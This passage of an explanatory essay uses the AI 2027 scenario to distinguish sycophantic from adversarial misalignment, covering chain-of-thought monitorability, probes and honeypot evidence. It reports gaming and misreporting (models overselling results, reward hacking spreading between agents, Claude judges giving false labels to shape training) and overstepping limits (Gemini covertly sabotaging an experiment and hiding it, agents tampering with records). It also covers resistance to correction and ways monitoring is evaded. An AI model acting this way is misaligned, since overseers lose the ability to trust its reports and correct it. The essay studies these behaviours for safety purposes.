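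In the scenario, Agent-4 avoids part of this problem by giving Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. It leaves the details for later. Gatlen credits Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with pointing out that this amounts to making Agent-5 corrigible, or willing to defer to its maker. Agent-4 also has far more researchers than OpenBrain had, and it can build copies of itself into the new design. But it still has to instil a goal reliably and check that it has succeeded, which OpenBrain failed to do. Gatlen's objection is a good reason to question the scenario's speed, but Agent-4 would be just as adversarial, since a model that stalls its own replacement is working against its developer.

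### How readable AI reasoning is in late 2026

The story also depends on humans being unable to read what the models are thinking. Today's models typically work through hard problems in writing before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. In AI 2027, Agent-3 instead feeds its internal state back into itself, which the scenario calls neuralese. A word or word fragment from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 16.6 bits of information (log₂ 100,000). The internal state consists of thousands of numbers and could carry over 1,000 times as much, but people can't read it.

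Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that this change would make commercial sense by April 2027. They add that models' reasoning might become unreadable in other ways, for instance if companies trained it to look nice. But they write that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

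In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. This is encouraging because a model that can't control its written reasoning will find it hard to keep a plan out of it.

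The news since then has been worse. In September, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported safety researchers' concerns that OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has since measured how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing down steps. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Deciding to mislead an overseer may well take less thought than solving a 40-minute maths problem.

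The trend seems to come from making models better in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models better at predicting text before any further training can also do more without written reasoning. Some design changes have the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, from AISI's tests of unreleased models, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

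Astra may also have moved partway towards neuralese. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs its internal state through the same layers several times before producing the next word. That would let it do more thinking between words. Agent-3 goes further and also stores its unreadable thoughts in a memory that its copies share.

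As of December 2026, the condition for a more optimistic story holds only in part. Monitors still read models' written reasoning, which AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes as a core part of oversight, but models depend less on written reasoning than they did a year ago. An adversarial model would be harder to notice if its reasoning were no longer readable, though that loss wouldn't itself make a model adversarial.

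Developers may be able to slow the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. In tests on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor, monitoring improved in all three. The method avoids training the model against a monitor, since that can teach a model to hide what the monitor is meant to detect.

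## What evidence can show, and where real AI systems fall

By October 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's most worried researchers have several pieces of evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company, but "no smoking gun".

One piece of evidence in AI 2027 comes from adding random noise to copies of Agent-4. Noise usually makes a model worse, but here it makes the copies better at some alignment tasks, though not at most other tasks. One explanation is that Agent-4 was using some of its ability to make itself do worse on those tasks, and the noise disrupted this.

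OpenBrain also gets warning signs from its probes, which it trains on many examples of bad behaviour, such as plotting against humans, and runs on the model's internal activity while the model works. The probes flag thoughts about deception and AI takeover. Agent-4 has to think about both when it does alignment research, but the probes sometimes fire during other work.

The rest of the case is about OpenBrain's own methods. Its researchers have built model organisms, models they deliberately made misaligned. The worst of these pretend to be aligned during training and testing, then behave very differently afterwards, and the company's techniques don't fix them. So if Agent-4 were adversarial, more training wouldn't reliably change it and the usual tests wouldn't reliably reveal it. That is a good reason to distrust Agent-4's clean test results, but it isn't evidence that the model is adversarial.

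Less worried colleagues reply that probes and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour) both produce false positives. OpenBrain cannot rule out that every flag is a false alarm. AI companies in the story already had lie detectors, but ignored them because they raised so many false alarms. Any single anomaly could also be an ordinary quirk of AI models, which sometimes do better with one prompt than another for no clear reason.

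In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gets better evidence, which settles the matter. It locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. Weaker models read the messages, and the alignment team uses Agent-4's lies to train a better lie detector. This and the contradictory answers from isolated copies reveal that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of AI models, and that it hid the discovery so it could use it to align the next model to itself.

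Agent-3's kind of dishonesty can't easily explain this. A model that wants to impress its trainers exaggerates its successes, but Agent-4 hid one of the most valuable results it could have reported. OpenBrain only finds this out after slowing down and bringing in dozens of outside experts. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that a real company wouldn't catch such a model at all.

### How much a test result is worth

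An example with invented numbers shows why a clean record is weak evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is adversarial, and the model passes a set of honeypots. An adversarial model would pass 95% of the time, and any other model 99%. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be adversarial and 190 of those would pass, along with 792 of the other 800. Of the 982 models that pass, 190 are adversarial, so passing lowers the chance that the model is adversarial only from 20% to about 19%.

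A developer can learn a lot from a honeypot, but mostly when the model fails it. If this model had failed, the chance that it was adversarial would have risen to 10 out of 18, or about 56%, because ten of the adversarial models and eight of the others would fail.

Developers can use model organisms to estimate the 95% figure, the rate at which an adversarial model would pass their tests, but not to determine whether their own model is adversarial. If deliberately misaligned models nearly always pass, then passing is very weak evidence that a model isn't adversarial.

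The effect of warning flags is easier to calculate using odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. If an adversarial model is twice as likely as any other to raise a flag, the flag doubles the odds to 2 to 4, which is a 33% chance. Three independent flags of this kind multiply the original odds by 2 × 2 × 2, giving 8 to 4, or a 67% chance.

This only works if the flags are independent. Three probes trained on similar examples might all fire for the same innocent reason, perhaps because the model is reading about AI takeover for its research. If they always fire together, they amount to one flag, and the chance that the model is adversarial stays at 33%. If, once the first has fired, each of the other two is only 1.2 times as likely to fire on an adversarial model as on a non-adversarial one, the chance rises to about 42%. OpenBrain's evidence is better than three similar probes would be, because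 the noise experiment works differently and it is harder to think of one innocent cause for both results.

The developer also needs to know how often harmless models set off each flag, which is hard to measure without a supply of models it knows to be harmless. It must also start with an estimate of how likely a model is to be misaligned. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland described a simulation he would like to build that would track a model's goals, what tests reveal about them and what the developer believes. He doubted that it would be very useful without a good way to make that starting estimate, and he called himself "generally confused" about the chance that alignment will go well.

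### Overselling and cheating

Researchers who study today's models mostly describe their findings in their own terms. The verdicts here come from applying the four questions to those findings.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) is based mainly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two Anthropic models that newer ones have since replaced. He gave them hard tasks, often difficult to check, and let them work alone for long periods. They exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while reporting that they had finished. Once, a model ran a script to set up some computers, saw it fail, and told him the job was done. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

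Greenblatt also used separate copies to review the work, and the write-ups often persuaded these reviewers that the work was better than it was. This resembles Agent-3's failure to judge Agent-4, except that the models Greenblatt used weren't plotting. When Greenblatt asked a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

Greenblatt calls this behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and doesn't think it reflects coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. He suspects that most of it comes from habits learned in training, along with motivated reasoning. By the four questions, these models are misaligned but not adversarial. They try to look successful and may be partly aware of it, but they don't seem to be protecting themselves from correction. Greenblatt's tasks were unusual, and he expects people who work closely with a model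 on ordinary programming to see much less of this behaviour.

He thinks there is about a 70% chance that these problems will be greatly reduced within a year. He is less hopeful about tasks where even experts disagree over what counts as good work. He also worries about how companies might make the problems disappear. Their training rewards cheating, but they choose among training methods partly by how well the resulting models behave in use. This favours models that cheat in training but behave well afterwards, such as schemers. Better visible behaviour could therefore mean either that a company has fixed an Agent-3 or that it has built an Agent-4.

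In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found the same overselling in a more controlled setting. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that asks models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they have never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, recent leading models achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gain, and their write-ups overstated the results.

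This also looks like Agent-3. A low score on AI research could in principle indicate sandbagging like Agent-4's, but inability is a simpler explanation. An inflated write-up also suggests that the model is trying to get credit for its work.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI 2027 applies its labels to the collective of AI copies, while most tests look at one copy at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when agents can see each other's work. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents from six leading models each had to solve a programming problem that included a faulty test. Correct code would fail that test, so agents could pass it only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade.

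Only 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models, cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

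Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' previous work. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

These results are a good reason to test agents in groups, since a model that is honest alone can cheat when it works with others. But they don't show a group working against its developer. All 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem, which would be surprising if the group had a lasting aim of its own. Many agents also seem to have taken an accepted cheat as permission to cheat. They often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, and a probe on a small open model found internal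 activity partway towards the activity seen when the model was told outright that cheating was allowed.

An agent that thinks cheating is allowed isn't scheming, so these agents, like Agent-3, aren't adversarially misaligned. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so it isn't clear how often such cheating would happen in ordinary work.

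### Sabotage and false labels in simulations

The findings closest to Agent-4 come from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for serious failures in models from six companies. They invented workplace scenarios, had an AI auditor play them out 20 times with each model, and used another model to classify what happened. Because they kept adjusting the scenarios until they found failures, and mostly used a few of the models to do so, their figures can't be used to rank models or estimate how common these failures are in real use.

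In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the main research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The team plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini has objected that this would leave the model unable to say it withdraws consent, and the project leader has overruled it. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues examine most closely, Gemini reasons that open resistance would fail. It secretly alters the experiment so that the removal does nothing, then reports that the run succeeded. It admits this only when the leader asks pointed questions, and later writes, "I actively hid my actions to avoid detection".

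Gemini intervened in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 did something covert once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Most of those ten sometimes interfered without permission, but they told the team. A model that blocks an experiment and says so commits a serious fault by overriding people, but by AI 2027's definition it isn't scheming against them.

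In its 11 covert runs, Gemini seems to meet all the conditions for the adversarial label. Its goal differed from that of the people in charge, it recognized the difference, and it deceived them to pursue its goal. But it opposed a particular experiment, and nothing in the scenario shows a lasting goal that it would pursue elsewhere. It also confessed under questioning in the main transcript, whereas Agent-4's isolated copies keep lying. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini remarked that the situation might be a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, too small a difference to show whether suspicion played a part. The runs suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro can behave adversarially in this situation, but nobody knows how often it would do so in a real one.

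Anthropic's Claude models did something that looks more like Agent-4's plan for Agent-5 when Lynch and colleagues asked them to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In each of the 18 transcripts, the other model had refused on ethical grounds, for example because the work would support mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers also told the Claude models in the prompt that the company would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse in this way.

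Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 74.4% of the time. When the models were instead told that the "compliant" label would be used to discourage the behaviour, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answers were the same, so the stated consequences must have changed the labels. The models sometimes stated this in their written reasoning. With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's rate fell to 6.7%, partly because it often declined to answer. Some Claude models still gave false labels even when the prompt let them decline to label.

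Giving a false label to protect a behaviour from training is deception aimed at the developer's ability to correct its models, and this kind of deception separates Agent-4 from Agent-3. But the judges were defending refusals that Anthropic might well want its models to make. Anthropic's constitution also tells Claude not to influence training in unauthorised ways, so the judges were breaking one part of their Spec to protect values they may have learned from another. They meet the test in this narrow setting, but their aims diverge much less from their developer's than Agent-4's do. Judges from other companies mislabelled far less often, at rates from 1.1% to 14.4%, though Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about.

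Another scenario shows how a model can do harm without opposing anyone. A startup founder asks an AI agent to help hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The models that tampered were obeying their user, and nothing about this suggests they had an aim of their own.

Incidents outside simulations can be harder to classify. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports three events that October in which agents probed its site for weaknesses and impersonated staff. The agents were taking part in an alignment evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs, and accessed no private data. Whether an agent attacks a website or breaks out of a test environment, the label depends on what it was trying to do. It was reckless if it ignored limits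 while attempting an assigned task, and adversarial if it was trying to escape its overseers. The attempted break-ins at Epoch AI don't by themselves show which kind these agents were.

### How people use the distinction

Lifland describes the change from Agent-3 to Agent-4 as gradual. In the AXRP interview, he described a range from sycophancy that needn't be very conscious to adversarial misalignment, which he explained as "actively thinking about how to deceive humans". Models with unwanted drives that the company notices but can't fully train out fall in between. He also used "coherently" almost as a synonym for "adversarially".

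This helps place the models Greenblatt describes, which sit near the sycophantic end. It works less well for Gemini's sabotage, in which a model deliberately deceived people without showing any coherent long-term goal. Lifland's wording is also a little stricter than AI 2027's, since a model could be willing to deceive people without currently thinking about how. He recalled giving the scenario's specific guess about AI goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, so a real adversarial model might have quite different goals from Agent-4.

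Some researchers think people are too quick to see scheming. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers had attributed human traits to their animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They warned that scheming research risked the same mistakes.

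Their warning applies to some of these findings more than others. Greenblatt's account is mostly one experienced user's impressions, though Epoch AI's test supports them. The Gemini transcript is a vivid example that researchers found by searching for one, and the 20 repeated runs only partly make up for that. The false labels are much harder to dismiss, because Lynch and colleagues changed only the stated consequences and the answers changed with them.

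The warning also applies to the test itself, which concerns what a model understands and is willing to do. A sceptic could accept every number from the labelling experiment and still deny that Claude was "willing" to deceive anyone. But if a model's labels depend on how the company will use them, a developer can't rely on it as a judge, whatever its state of mind. The experiment can detect that dependence without settling whether Claude was willing to deceive.
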